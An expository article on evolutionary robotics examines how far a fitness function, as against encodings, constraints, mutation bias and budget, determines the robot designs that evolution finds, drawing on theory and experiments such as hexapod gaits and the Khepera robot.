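# How far a fitness function determines what evolution finds in artificial agents

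## What a fitness function specifies and what it leaves open

Evolutionary robotics designs robots or simulated creatures by a computer version of selective breeding. A program generates a population of candidate designs, tests and scores each one, and breeds the next population from the high scorers. The fitness function is the rule that computes the score. Research groups in the United States, Switzerland, Britain and Italy pioneered the field in the early 1990s (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016, *Evolutionary Robotics*). Most of the work is on evolving robots' control systems. A smaller part is on evolving their bodies, or on evolving body and control system together, called co-optimization.

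The candidates are embodied agents. Each acts through a physical or simulated body, whose movements change what the agent senses next. The claim that the fitness function determines what evolution finds is ambiguous, though it seems natural because the experimenter usually specifies only how to score an agent and leaves its design to the search. Naming the parts of the procedure makes the ambiguity easier to see.

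### The evolutionary loop

Suppose an experimenter wants a simulated six-legged robot to walk, and scores each candidate by the distance it travels in ten seconds. Parker, Asaro and O'Connor (2026), in *Decentralized Evolution of Hexapod Gaits with Independent Leg Controllers*, ran almost this experiment, with a window of twenty seconds, and their settings can supply the example with numbers. Their robot has three joints in each leg, eighteen in all. Each joint swings back and forth along a sine wave:

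θ(t) = A sin(2πft + φ) + O

Here θ(t) is the angle of the joint at time t, A is how far it swings to either side, φ is the timing of the swing and O is the angle it swings around. The frequency f is the same for every joint and does not evolve. Each joint has three evolving numbers, which makes nine per leg and 54 for the robot.

Those 54 numbers are the genotype, the inherited description that the program copies and mutates. The phenotype is the body and controller that the program builds from them, and the robot's resulting gait. The encoding is the rule that turns the genotype into the phenotype. Here each number sets one property of one joint, which *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (Tarapore and Mouret, 2014) calls a direct encoding. A generative encoding uses the same gene for many traits, so one mutation could lengthen the stride of all six legs.

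The controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. It is often a small neural network, but the sine-wave controller is very simple because its only input is time. Morphology means the body's shape, materials, sensors and actuators. Parker and colleagues kept the morphology fixed and evolved only the controller.

The search then runs as follows.

1. The program fills a starting population with random genotypes.
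2. It builds the phenotype that belongs to each genotype.
3. It puts each robot on the simulated ground, lets it move for ten seconds and computes its fitness from what happened.
4. It draws parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. Under the rule that Parker and colleagues used, the chance of drawing candidate i is its share of the total, F(i) / ΣF(j), so a robot that travelled four metres is twice as likely to breed as one that travelled two.
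5. It makes offspring by mixing the numbers of two parents (crossover) and altering some values at random (mutation).
6. It returns to step 2 with the new population, and stops after a set number of generations or when some candidate is good enough.

*Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux and colleagues, 2015) describes the same cycle for the field as a whole. The fitness function is used only at the end of step 3. In the hexapod experiment it is F = d, where d is the greatest distance from the start that the robot reaches along one axis during the test. A robot that lurches forward and then rolls back is still scored on the farthest point it reached. The formula has no term for balance or for the use of legs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) also uses a legged robot to explain what a fitness function is, but measures how far it walks before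 it falls. A robot that topples forward and slides gains from the slide under the first measure but not under the second.

A fitness landscape consists of the possible designs, their scores, and the experimenter's definition of which designs are close together. Designs one mutation apart are neighbours. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, treat the landscape as a network in which each node is a robot body and each link joins two bodies that differ in a single building block. A local maximum is a design that scores at least as well as all its neighbours, though a better one may exist farther away. Tarapore and Mouret warn that picturing the landscape as three-dimensional hills and valleys can mislead when genotypes have many dimensions. A gait that seems stuck on a peak when only two of its 54 numbers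 vary may be easy to improve by varying a third.

### Three readings of one claim

It helps to write out what the search actually works with. Let g be a genotype, D the encoding, W the surroundings and T the length of the test, and let B stand for the behaviour that results. The score of g is then

s(g) = F(B(D(g), W, T)).

Selection works on s, not on the F that the experimenter has in mind, and s changes whenever D, W or T changes, even if F stays the same.

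One meaning of "the fitness function fixes the solution" is that it fixes which solutions count as best. This is true almost by definition if everything else in the formula, and the set of available genotypes, is already fixed, but it is not true of F alone. When fitness is distance travelled, for example, cutting the test from ten seconds to one may let a long-legged robot that falls on its face beat every walker. There can also be more than one best solution, since two quite different gaits can cover the same distance.

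The claim can also mean that the fitness function fixes which solutions the search can reach, or, more strongly, which ones turn up in a given run. In an invented example, a robot's best gait covers nine metres and another covers six, but every gradual path between them passes through a stage where the legs are out of step and the robot covers only two. Whether a population of six-metre walkers can reach the nine-metre gait depends on which mutations are possible. Small mutations lead to the two-metre stage, where selection removes the mutants, but a mutation that shifts the timing of three legs at once might skip that stage. If such a mutation is possible but arises in only one run out of a thousand, an experimenter who does ten runs will very probably see only six-metre walkers. The best design may therefore be unreachable, or reachable but absent from a given run. *The arrival of the frequent*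 (Schaper and Louis, 2014) shows a similar effect in a model of RNA, where common forms can take over a population although much fitter, rarer ones are potentially accessible.

The readings differ even for a seemingly harmless change to the fitness function, such as adding ten metres to every robot's score. The order of the candidates stays the same, and so does the best one. But under the proportional rule of step 4, the four-metre robot's odds against the two-metre robot drop from 4:2 to 14:12, which makes selection much weaker. An algorithm that uses only ranks would select exactly as before.

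### What lies outside the score

An unspecified constraint is anything outside the fitness function that excludes some solutions or makes some likelier than others. The walking robot has at least these:

- Components: the robot consists of hinged legs and motors, so no wheel can appear, however far a wheeled robot would roll.
- Body: no motor in the hexapod experiment can turn more than 5 degrees in a time step of 32 milliseconds. If the shared frequency were one cycle per second, a joint could not follow a swing wider than about 25 degrees to either side.
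- Encoding and mutation: every joint repeats at the same frequency, so a gait in which one leg steps twice for each step of its neighbour has no genotype at all.
- Surroundings: gravity, friction and the shape of the ground affect the distance, and so do the approximations and errors of the simulator's physics. Parker and colleagues chose friction for a moderate grip; on a slippery floor the same 54 numbers would give another score.
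- Evaluation procedure: the length of the test, the number of trials and the starting posture decide which abilities have a chance to show.
- Starting population: a search that begins from random numbers and one that begins from copies of a hand-made gait start in different parts of the landscape.

Parker and colleagues compared two evaluation procedures under the same fitness function, F = d, and got different results. They kept a separate population of 50 controllers for each of the robot's six legs, so they needed a way to score a single leg. In one method, the program assembled 50 whole robots by drawing one controller from each population, and credited all six legs with the distance their robot covered. In the other, cooperative coevolution, it tested each leg together with the best legs of the previous generation. With the amount of simulation held equal and ten runs per condition,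 the first method produced gaits that carried the robot farther, and produced them sooner. The comparison does not isolate the choice of partners, because cooperative coevolution needs six times as many simulations per generation and so ran for only 500 generations, against 3,000 for the first method.

So far, the program has chosen parents only by the fitness function. In embodied evolution, a group of robots runs the algorithm among themselves and passes on genotypes when they meet, so reproduction also depends on meetings. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017), a review of the method, points out that a robot's behaviour affects how often it meets others, and hence how often it reproduces. Robots can therefore evolve to seek encounters whether or not encounters help with the task.

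### Limits and biases

Some of these constraints are limits, which make a solution impossible, and others are biases, which make it rarer or harder to reach. Both occur in experiments that build bodies with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a point in space and returns what belongs there. In *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), the program that builds the robot stops once it has placed ten modules, so an eleven-module robot cannot occur, whatever it would have scored. *Interoceptive robustness through environment-mediated morphological development* (2018) uses CPPNs for soft robots on a grid of 1,000 cells, and notes that this encoding steers the search towards symmetrical and regular patterns. This is a bias because it does not by itself rule out a lopsided robot.

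A limit removes designs from the set of candidates, so it can change which one is best. A bias in how mutation produces designs changes the odds of finding the best design but not which design is best. More computing time can overcome a bias but not a limit. In practice the distinction is not sharp, since a design that arises once in a trillion mutations is practically impossible to find for a program that can try only a million.

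Biologists who study how embryonic development shapes evolution have long argued over whether development limits which variants can arise and whether it makes some more likely than others. An influential 1985 definition put both effects under the name "developmental constraint". In *The logic of monsters*, Cao, Garai and colleagues (2024) see a problem with the idea of bias, because calling a process biased requires knowing how it would look without the bias, and nobody can observe how animals would vary if they did not develop. They still hold that development and mutation generate variants, and that selection can sort only the variants that have arisen.

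The same division applies to robots, but the difficulty is smaller because an experimenter can change the encoding and leave the rest alone, or generate thousands of random genotypes and count what they build before any selection takes place. Even so, "biased" still means biased relative to a chosen baseline, which could give equal weight to every possible body or to every genotype.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

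A theoretical result holds in every case that meets its stated assumptions. Theory can prove that a rare design may fail to arise in the time available, but not that a particular simulator, with its contact forces and rounding errors, meets the assumptions behind the proof.

The main tool for identifying causes in actual systems is the controlled experiment, which changes one factor and keeps everything else, including the fitness function, the same. Doncieux and colleagues insist on repeated runs with statistical tests, because every mutation involves chance, and on control experiments that rule out other explanations. Tarapore and Mouret compared five encodings on the same six-legged walking task. Thomson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding fitness landscapes in morpho-evolution via local optima networks*, compared three encodings of a virtual robot and found that they differed in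 how easily the search escapes local maxima.

Changing only one factor in an experiment is hard. In an earlier paper, *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), Mertan and Cheney asked why populations settle too soon on one body. They suspected that controllers fit their present bodies so closely that any new body scores badly at first. To test this, they compared learnable controllers with a fixed one that could not adapt to any body. But the fixed controller also had no sensory input, so the two conditions differed in sensing as well as learning.

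A complete map of a design space shows what a search missed, which repeated runs of the search cannot show. In 2025, Mertan and Cheney trained controllers for all 1,305,840 viable bodies in one design space. If a search in that space ends on a mediocre body, they can look up whether a better one existed and how many mutations away it was. Mapping every body required a small space, a grid of three cells by three. The scores are also estimates, since each is the best result of a limited amount of training, and the order of the top bodies was still changing when training stopped.

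Doncieux and colleagues note that something that happened once supports only the conclusion that it can happen. A case report can therefore refute a universal claim, such as that a reward for distance always yields walking, but it can't show how often exceptions occur. Lehman and colleagues put out a call for anecdotes and, from 90 submissions, chose and printed 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results. They take the variety of the stories as a sign that such surprises are common. But a call for surprises doesn't collect the uneventful runs, which are needed to calculate a rate.

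Tests on physical hardware show whether a result depended on the simulator. Doncieux and colleagues report that designs evolved in simulation usually do not work on the real robot, a discrepancy called the reality gap. Such a failure indicates that the design relied partly on the simulated surroundings, but not on which feature of them. Hardware also imposes constraints that the fitness function does not specify. Robots wear out, a single machine can realistically perform only a few hundred evaluations, and the light in the laboratory can affect the score.

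## Why one fitness function allows many outcomes in theory

Two runs of the same evolutionary program with the same fitness function can end on different robots, because the program draws parents and mutations at random. The outcome of a search is therefore a probability distribution over designs. If x is the best design at the end of a run, its probability is

P(x | F, D, M, X₀, W, T, n).

As before, F is the fitness function, D is the encoding, W is the surroundings and T is the length of the test. M is the rule that mutates and mixes genotypes, X₀ is the starting population, and n is the budget, the number of candidates the program can test. The rule for choosing parents matters too.

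The claim that F determines the outcome could mean that this distribution is narrow, so that nearly every run ends on the same design. That narrowness is due to F only if the distribution also stays roughly where it is when the other items change. Ten runs may instead all end on one gait because the encoding can hardly build any other.

Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, wrote out the distribution for a standard genetic algorithm whose genotypes are strings of bits. He treated the whole population as the state of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. If p₀ lists the probabilities of all possible starting populations, then the probabilities after t generations are

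p(t) = p₀(CMS)ᵗ.

C, M and S are tables that give the probability of passing from any population to any other through crossover, mutation and selection, respectively. The scores affect only S, while C and M determine which variants arise from given parents. Nobody can calculate the product of these tables for a realistic robot, since even ten strings of ten bits can form 2¹⁰⁰ populations, about 10³⁰. Researchers therefore estimate the distribution of outcomes by running the search many times.

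### Ranks and ties

Many programs choose parents by rank alone. In a tournament, for instance, the program picks two candidates at random and breeds from the higher scorer. Suppose an experimenter replaces every score s with h(s), where h is any strictly increasing function, such as the cube. Every comparison has the same result as before, so with the same random numbers the program picks the same parents and produces the same offspring in every generation. The fitness function F therefore affects the distribution over outcomes only through the order in which it ranks candidates.

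Squaring the distances to favour long walks changes nothing under rank selection. Under proportional selection, it raises the odds of a four-metre robot against a two-metre robot from 2:1 to 4:1. When a score is the average of several trials, transforming each distance before averaging can change the ranking of robots, even if the transformation preserves the order of single trials. For example, a robot that covers 0 metres in one trial and 9 in the next averages 4.5 and beats a robot that covers 4 metres twice. If the experimenter takes the square root of each distance before averaging, the scores become 1.5 and 2, and the steadier robot wins.

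When two different gaits score exactly the same, a selection rule based only on scores cannot favour either. Suppose 80 of 100 robots use one gait and 20 use the other, and mutation never changes a robot's gait. Random draws will eventually eliminate one gait, and the more common gait has an 80% chance of surviving. These odds depend on how many robots start with each gait.

Two agents with equal fitness can still differ in how well their offspring score. If most mutations ruin one agent's gait and few ruin the other's, the sturdier gait becomes more common over the generations. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because the sturdier form sits on a broad, flat region of the fitness landscape. Schaper and Louis observed this in simulated RNA at high mutation rates, where the effect made it harder for a rare, fragile structure to take over.

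### Convergence in the limit

Given unlimited time, some evolutionary algorithms are certain to find and keep a genotype with the highest possible score. Rudolph showed that the standard genetic algorithm is not one of them, because mutation keeps destroying and recreating optimal genotypes. But if the program also stores a copy of the best genotype found so far, the probability that the stored copy is optimal tends to 1.

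That proof does not cover elitist algorithms, in which the best candidate remains in the population and goes on breeding. Rudolph (1996), in *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces*, gave a proof for them that rests on two conditions. The best score must never get worse from one generation to the next. And from any population without an optimum, the next generation must have at least some fixed probability δ > 0 of containing one. The probability of failing t times in a row is then at most

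(1 − δ)ᵗ,

which shrinks to zero as t grows. Ordinary mutation of bit strings meets the second condition. If each of ℓ bits flips with probability q, any string turns into any other with a probability of at least the smaller of q^ℓ and (1 − q)^ℓ, which is tiny but never zero.

The theorem holds for any fitness function on such strings, however rugged its landscape. In the limit, the search reaches the best available score whatever the encoding, mutation rate or starting population. Fitness alone still does not fix the result, because the encoding determines which genotypes are available, and the search can never produce a gait that the encoding cannot express. The theorem also guarantees only the best score, so if a thousand designs share that score, it does not determine which of them the search will find.

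The conditions also exclude some common programs. For example, a program may keep a single parent, change one gene by one small step at a time and accept only offspring that score no worse. Such a program can stay on a local maximum forever, because no single mutation leads to anything as good. Genotypes made of real numbers, like the hexapod's 54, need further assumptions, because a random change has zero probability of landing exactly on an isolated point. The proof also assumes that a genotype always receives the same score. If the score varies from test to test, the program may keep a poor robot that had one lucky trial.

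Even where the conditions hold, the search can take extremely long to find the optimum. For a string of 50 bits, each with a 2% chance of flipping, the worst case requires all 50 to flip at once, which has a probability of 0.02⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁵. With 100 offspring a generation, Rudolph's bound guarantees a 50% chance of success only after about 6 × 10⁸² generations. Testing every possible string would take about 10¹⁵ tests. A real search may be much faster than the bound, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Rudolph remarked in 1994 that convergence alone is of no practical interest, because a computer can list all members of a finite set in finite time. Rudolph (1997), in *Genetic algorithms*, discusses a more useful measure, the expected time until the search first finds the optimum.

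### No free lunch

A general guarantee of speed would be worth more than a guarantee of eventual success. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method can have one unless it comes with assumptions about the fitness function. Let f be an assignment of scores to genotypes, a the search algorithm, m the number of different genotypes it has tested, and y the list of scores it has seen. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

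Σ P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible f. Averaged over all possible fitness functions, evolution does no better than random search, and hill climbing does no better than deliberately walking downhill.

For example, suppose there are three designs and each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible fitness functions. Any method that tests two different designs will find a score of 1 under six of the eight functions. Using the first score to choose the second design does not help, because half of the functions consistent with the first score give the second design a 0 and half give it a 1.

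The theorem requires a finite set of genotypes and a finite set of scores, which any computer program satisfies. It counts only tests of new genotypes, so a program that keeps retesting old ones can be worse than random search in practice. It measures performance by the scores seen, not by computing time, and gives every possible f equal weight.

Most objections to the theorem concern the equal weight it gives to every possible function. Experimenters do not draw their problems at random from all these functions. In a typical one, neighbouring genotypes have unrelated scores, whereas a robot that swings its leg one degree farther will usually walk about as far as before. A method that searches near its best finds can exploit this. Wolpert and Macready accept that no practitioner faces a uniform mix of problems, but they reply that structure helps only if the algorithm fits it, so the mere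 existence of some structure is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. The theorem does not show that evolution is useless for designing robots, but any advantage evolution has over random search must come from a match between the landscape and the way the program moves through it.

Wolpert and Macready note that the theorem still holds if the sum runs only over the ways of shuffling one fixed set of scores among the genotypes. This variant bears more directly on the fitness function. If F and the set of designs stay the same, each one-to-one encoding assigns the same scores to the genotypes in a different arrangement, and all the possible encodings together produce exactly those shuffles. So, averaged over all such encodings, every search method does equally well on the same fitness function. If evolution finds good walkers faster than random search does with one encoding, it must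 do worse than random search with some others.

### Bias in the supply of variation

Mutation produces some variants far more often than others. One reason is that many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. Random mutation is usually more likely to reach a phenotype that a million genotypes produce than one that only two produce.

Schaper and Louis calculated how long a population has to wait for a particular new form. Let φ be the average probability that one mutation turns a genotype for the present form into a genotype for the new one. A population of N genotypes, each L letters long and with a mutation probability μ per letter, then produces the new form about NLμφ times per generation. The number of generations after which it has appeared with probability α is

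t(α) = −ln(1 − α) / (NLμφ).

A form that is a thousand times rarer among the mutants takes a thousand times longer to appear. Its fitness does not affect this wait, because selection cannot favour a form that does not yet exist.

The theory was tested on a model of RNA in which the genotype is a sequence of 20 letters and the phenotype is the shape it folds into. The sequences can fold into 11,219 shapes. Starting from one of the most common, the simulated population found the most frequent alternatives within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, it had still missed more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could in principle have produced. Discovery was slower than the basic theory predicts because similar sequences tend to have similar mutants, but a single correction factor made the predictions match the results for all shapes.

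Schaper and Louis found that common forms can take over ahead of much fitter ones. They compared two competing improvements on a starting shape. The more common one made up 6.7% of the starting shape's mutants, and the fitter one made up 0.15%. No single mutation led from the more common shape to the fitter one, so a population that had settled on the more common shape was on a separate fitness peak.

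Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found the same effect in biomorphs, branching line drawings specified by nine genes, which Richard Dawkins invented to demonstrate the power of selection. They drew all 46,118,408 biomorphs within a fixed range of gene values, then simulated populations of 500 that could evolve into either of two fitter forms. Mutation produced the less fit of the two about fifty times as often. The less fit form usually took over first at every combination of fitness values they tried, and in most runs it did so before the fitter form had appeared.

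How often mutation produces each candidate can also settle the outcome when all the candidates are equally fit. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) evolved sets of square tiles that stick together edge to edge. A shape's fitness depended only on how close it came to having 16 tiles, so all 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes had the same top score. Only 17 of these shapes, about a millionth of the total, look the same after a quarter turn, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations.

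The explanation is that a symmetrical shape needs few instructions. One rule for joining two tiles can serve at several places, and the rest of the genotype can then vary without altering the shape, so a great many genotypes build it. Johnston and colleagues compare this with random typing. To type a thousand digits of 010101… by chance takes a thousand lucky keystrokes, but a short program that prints them takes only 21. For encodings that meet fairly general conditions, the probability that a random genotype builds phenotype p is at most

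2^(−aK(p) − b),

where K(p) estimates the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants for the encoding. Complex forms must be rare among random genotypes, although simple ones need not be common. When Johnston and colleagues sampled 100 million genotypes without any selection, the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes closely matched those from the evolutionary runs.

Selection may also produce symmetry, so a symmetrical evolved design does not prove that supply was responsible. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) suggests that simple physical laws and constraints often have simple, symmetrical optima. A walking robot may be symmetrical because its encoding repeats parts, or because symmetrical robots walk straighter. The tile experiment separates the two explanations because all 16-tile shapes scored the same. Johnston and colleagues also found an excess of symmetry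 in real protein complexes, but they had no such control there, and they concede that the close numerical agreement with their tiles is probably partly luck.

### A worked example

Suppose a program makes 100 offspring a generation for 500 generations. The starting design scores 1, design A scores 2 and design B scores 3. Mutation produces A once in 100 offspring and B once in a million, whatever the parent.

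A appears about once a generation on average, and the chance that it appears within the first five generations is over 99%. The whole run makes 50,000 offspring, so the chance that B appears at all is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^50,000 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. The other 95% of runs can end with nothing better than A. If B scored a thousand instead of 3, the figure would be exactly the same. An experimenter who did ten runs would have a 61% chance of never seeing B, and might well conclude that A was the best design the fitness function allowed.

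Stronger selection helps only in the few runs where B appears. Under proportional selection, a single B among 99 copies of A has a 22% chance of leaving no offspring. An elitist program would always keep it. But even with perfect selection, no more than 5% of runs would find B.

### When selection or a larger budget overcomes the bias

Running evolution for more generations makes B more likely to appear. It has an even chance after about 6,900 generations and a 95% chance after about 30,000. An experimenter could also put B into the starting population, but would have to know what it looked like in advance.

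Extra generations help in the example because any parent can produce B. Suppose instead that only the starting design can, and that A replaces it within ten generations. Then only about 1,000 offspring could be B, the probability drops to 0.1%, and a longer run adds almost nothing. Stronger selection lowers the probability further because A takes over sooner. Martin and colleagues observed this with the biomorphs, where the fitter form had a slightly better chance of appearing when the more common form had only a small advantage. A larger population would still help, since with three million offspring in the first generation, B would have a 95% chance of appearing alongside A, and selection could then favour the better of the two.

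Biologists have measured this change from one regime to the other in terms of the mutation supply, which is the population size multiplied by the mutation rate. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* reports simulations by Cano and colleagues of how proteins adapt. At a supply of about 10⁻⁴, the changes that took over were in direct proportion to the mutation bias. At high supply the influence of the bias fell towards zero, with most of the fall between 0.01 and 1. When several useful mutations are present at once, they compete and the fitter ones tend to win, which biologists call clonal interference. *Evolution of Ivermectin Resistance in the Nematode Model Caenorhabditis elegans* describes simulated worms evolving resistance to a drug. In populations of 200, any resistance mutation had a similar chance of taking over, while in populations of 1,000 or 2,000, those with larger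 effects tended to dominate.

These thresholds do not apply directly to robots. A robotics program may mutate every offspring, giving it a high total supply of mutations, yet still produce a particular design very rarely. In the worked example, design B appears once in 10,000 generations.

Selection helps most when a rare design can arise through common steps. Suppose B differs from the starting design by three changes, each of which occurs independently in one out of 100 offspring. All three occur together in one offspring in a million, as before. But if each change improves the score by itself, and all offspring descend from the best design so far, each step takes about 1.6 generations on average, and B appears after about five. If the changes are useless until all three are present, selection doesn't speed up the search for B in this way.

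Dawkins used biomorphs to argue for cumulative selection. Martin and colleagues calculated that one beetle-like biomorph is at least 13 mutations away from a dot. The chance of making those 13 mutations in one given order is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A fitness function that rewards every intermediate form makes success exponentially more likely. Martin and colleagues point out that Dawkins's argument depends on such a function, whose score rises at many steps. Mutations that leave the form unchanged can reduce the number of steps at which the score must rise, because they carry the population to genotypes from which a larger change of form is one mutation away. If the objective is deceptive, a score based on the final goal does not rise along the way.

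### Developmental constraints in biology

Biologists have long argued over how development affects evolution. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised those who divided organisms into separate traits and explained each one as an adaptation. They held that body plans and growth restrict the paths open to selection, and that some traits are by-products of others. The broad definition of developmental constraint comes from a 1985 review by John Maynard Smith and colleagues. Adaptationists reply that a missing form is weak evidence of constraint, since selection may have removed it many times, and that breeders have changed most traits they tried to change. They add that development itself evolves, so selection may have shaped the constraints on it. Johnston and colleagues concede that their argument may fail for traits affected by many genes, such as body size, because variation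 may be available in nearly every direction. Their argument is stronger for the origin of new forms over long periods.

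## Experiments that change or remove the objective

One way to find out how much the fitness function contributes to a result is to change it while keeping the body, the encoding and the surroundings the same. Some fitness functions prescribe much of the solution by rewarding particular movements, while others reward only completing the task. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, chooses parents without measuring progress towards the task.

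### How much a fitness function prescribes

In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) surveyed experiments with real robots. They sorted the fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer had to know about the solution beforehand.

| Class | What the program scores | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Match between the robot's outputs and known correct ones | Very high |
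| Behavioural | How the robot acts | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill first, then harder ones | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | How the robot acts and what it accomplishes | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | Performance in surroundings that become harder | Moderate |
| Competitive | Performance against other evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Success or failure at the whole task | Very low |

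To evolve a robot that avoids obstacles, a designer might reward it for turning whenever its front sensors detect something close. Nelson and colleagues call this kind of reward a behavioural term. They point out that the robot then evolves to turn when its front sensors are active, but it avoids objects only if the designer was right about the effect of turning. An aggregate term measures only what the robot achieves. For a robot that carries objects to a nest, it could be the number of objects in the nest at the end of the trial.

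Behavioural and tailored functions are by far the largest group in the survey. Even a term that measures success can contain a guess about the solution. For example, if a robot has to reach a lamp, the designer may give partial credit for ending close to it. This assumes that closer is better, which can be false when there are walls and corridors.

An aggregate function lets the robot solve the task in any way, but at the start it often gives every robot a score of zero, so the program picks parents at random. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. For example, if one random controller in a million can bring an object to the nest, a starting population of 100 has a 99.99% chance of containing none that can. Nelson and colleagues suggest starting with a tailored function and switching to an aggregate one once some robots can do the task, even if badly.

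The most complex behaviours in the survey combined three or four basic skills, and three of the four papers it cites for these used fitness functions that included relatively little prior knowledge. That is weak evidence for such functions, because the tasks differed and, as the survey acknowledges, failed attempts mostly go unpublished. The ranking also leaves out the knowledge that designers put into the sensors, motors, training surroundings and starting conditions. An experiment with an aggregate fitness function may therefore still depend heavily on what its designer knew.

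Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, describe fitness functions along three dimensions:

- Functional or behavioural: a functional term measures the workings that should cause a behaviour, such as how fast a walking robot's controller oscillates. A behavioural term measures the effect, such as the distance covered.
- External or internal: an external term needs information that the robot cannot sense, such as its exact distance from an obstacle. An internal term uses the robot's own readings, such as its energy level.
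- Explicit or implicit: an explicit function places many constraints on the solution and an implicit one places few. The number of terms is a rough guide.

"Behavioural" has nearly opposite meanings in the two schemes. Floreano and Urzelai count distance covered as a behavioural measure, but Nelson and colleagues would call it aggregate because it ignores how the robot moved.

Floreano and Urzelai's own experiment used a behavioural, internal and implicit fitness function. A wheeled robot earned a point for every time step it spent on a grey patch of floor while a lamp there was on. The lamp came on only if the robot drove over a black patch at the other end of the arena. The function did not reward finding the black patch, avoiding walls or heading for the light.

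A purely functional score can miss a fault in the body, because the controller's internal signals may look perfect even when a worn wheel makes the robot veer to one side. A behavioural score drops when the robot veers, so selection favours controllers that compensate. But a robot can also score well in ways the designer did not have in mind, such as crawling instead of walking.

### Why extra terms usually narrow behaviour

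If a robot's score is the product of terms that each lie between 0 and 1, it can reach 0.4 only if every term is at least 0.4. Multiplying by another such term can never raise a robot's score, and it rules out any robot that gets less than 0.4 on the new term. For example, a walker, a hopper and a crawler may all move at 60% of the maximum speed and score 0.6. If the experimenter multiplies speed by a term that is normally 1 but falls to 0.2 when the robot's belly touches the floor, the crawler drops to 0.12 and the other two still score 0.6.

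Sums work differently, because a robot can make up for a low value on one term with a high value on another. Floreano and Urzelai give an imaginary example of a legged robot with the fitness function

f = c + d,

where c grows with the current sent to the motors and d is highest when the belly is off the floor. If c were the only term, a robot that stood still on straight legs would score nothing. Adding d gives it a respectable score, so here the extra term lets in a new behaviour. Floreano and Urzelai warn that a robot evolved with this function may dance without getting anywhere.

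They compare it with a second imaginary function,

f = 2a + bd,

where a is high when the legs oscillate at a chosen frequency and b is the distance covered. They expect this one to produce efficient and specific gaits, but to need more generations and a larger population. Their reason is that more constraints tend to create more local maxima and make the bootstrap problem worse. If so, an extra term can both reduce the number of designs that count as good and make the remaining ones harder to reach. Neither experiment has data behind it, however.

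The number of terms in a fitness function is only a rough measure of how much the function constrains behaviour. A single term that rewards one exact pattern of leg movements constrains behaviour more than two terms, speed and distance, multiplied together. A term that has the same value for every possible robot adds no constraint.

### A formula with two equal maxima

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved a controller for a real robot that had to keep moving without hitting anything. The robot was a Khepera, a round machine 55 mm across with a wheel on each side. It had eight infrared proximity sensors, six at one end and two at the other. The fitness function was

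Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i).

All three variables run from 0 to 1:

- V is the average speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn. A parked robot has V = 0 and scores nothing.
- Δv is the difference between the two wheel speeds, counting opposite directions as opposite signs. It is 0 when the robot drives straight and 1 when it spins on the spot at full speed.
- i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. It approaches 1 when the robot is almost touching a wall.

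A robot that drives straight at half speed with a highest sensor reading of 0.1 scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45. One that spins on the spot at full speed has V = 1 but a middle term of zero, so it scores 0. The square root increases the penalty for slight curves. A difference of 0.04 between the wheels lowers the score by 20%, from 0.45 to 0.36. Without the root, the same difference would lower it by 4%.

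The experiment ran entirely on the physical robot, in a loop of corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. Each of the 80 controllers in a generation drove the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. A generation took about 39 minutes, so 100 generations took around 65 hours. In the first generations most robots rotated in place, and the best ones crept straight ahead at about 2 mm per second. V is only 0.025 at that speed, but creeping still scored higher than spinning at full speed, which the formula scores as zero. By about the fiftieth generation, the best robots drove smoothly round the whole loop without touching the walls.

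The formula does not specify a direction of travel. Reversing both wheels changes neither V nor Δv, and Floreano and Mondada note that the function has two equal maxima, one for each direction. Yet in all their experiments the robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor end in front. Robots that drove the other way tended to get stuck in sharp corners or miss a wall at their side, so they scored less in the corridor and soon disappeared from the population. This difference came from the sensor layout, and with the six sensors at the other end the same formula would presumably have favoured the opposite direction.

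Cruising speed also settled at a value that the formula does not specify. The first term rewards speed up to the robot's maximum of 80 mm per second, but the best robots never exceeded 48, even in open stretches and even when evolution continued to the 200th generation. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the 300 milliseconds between sensor updates. At full speed the robot would travel 24 mm between two readings, and in the narrowest passages it had only 25 mm to spare in total. At 48 mm per second it travels about 14 mm. The explanation fits these numbers, but they did not test it by evolving robots with faster sensors or in a wider corridor.

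All the robots tested also had a preferred side for turning. Unlike the direction of travel, this preference depended partly on chance, because it varied with the starting conditions of the run, such as the random initial connection strengths. An experimenter who saw only one run could not tell which of the two traits depended on chance.

The controller's structure mattered as well. Floreano and Mondada compared the evolved robots with a hand-designed vehicle whose sensors act directly on its motors. That vehicle stops when its left and right sensors are equally active, because both motors slow to zero. The best evolved robots did not get stuck. Their networks had feedback connections between the two motor outputs, so the wheel speeds depended partly on what the robot had just been doing.

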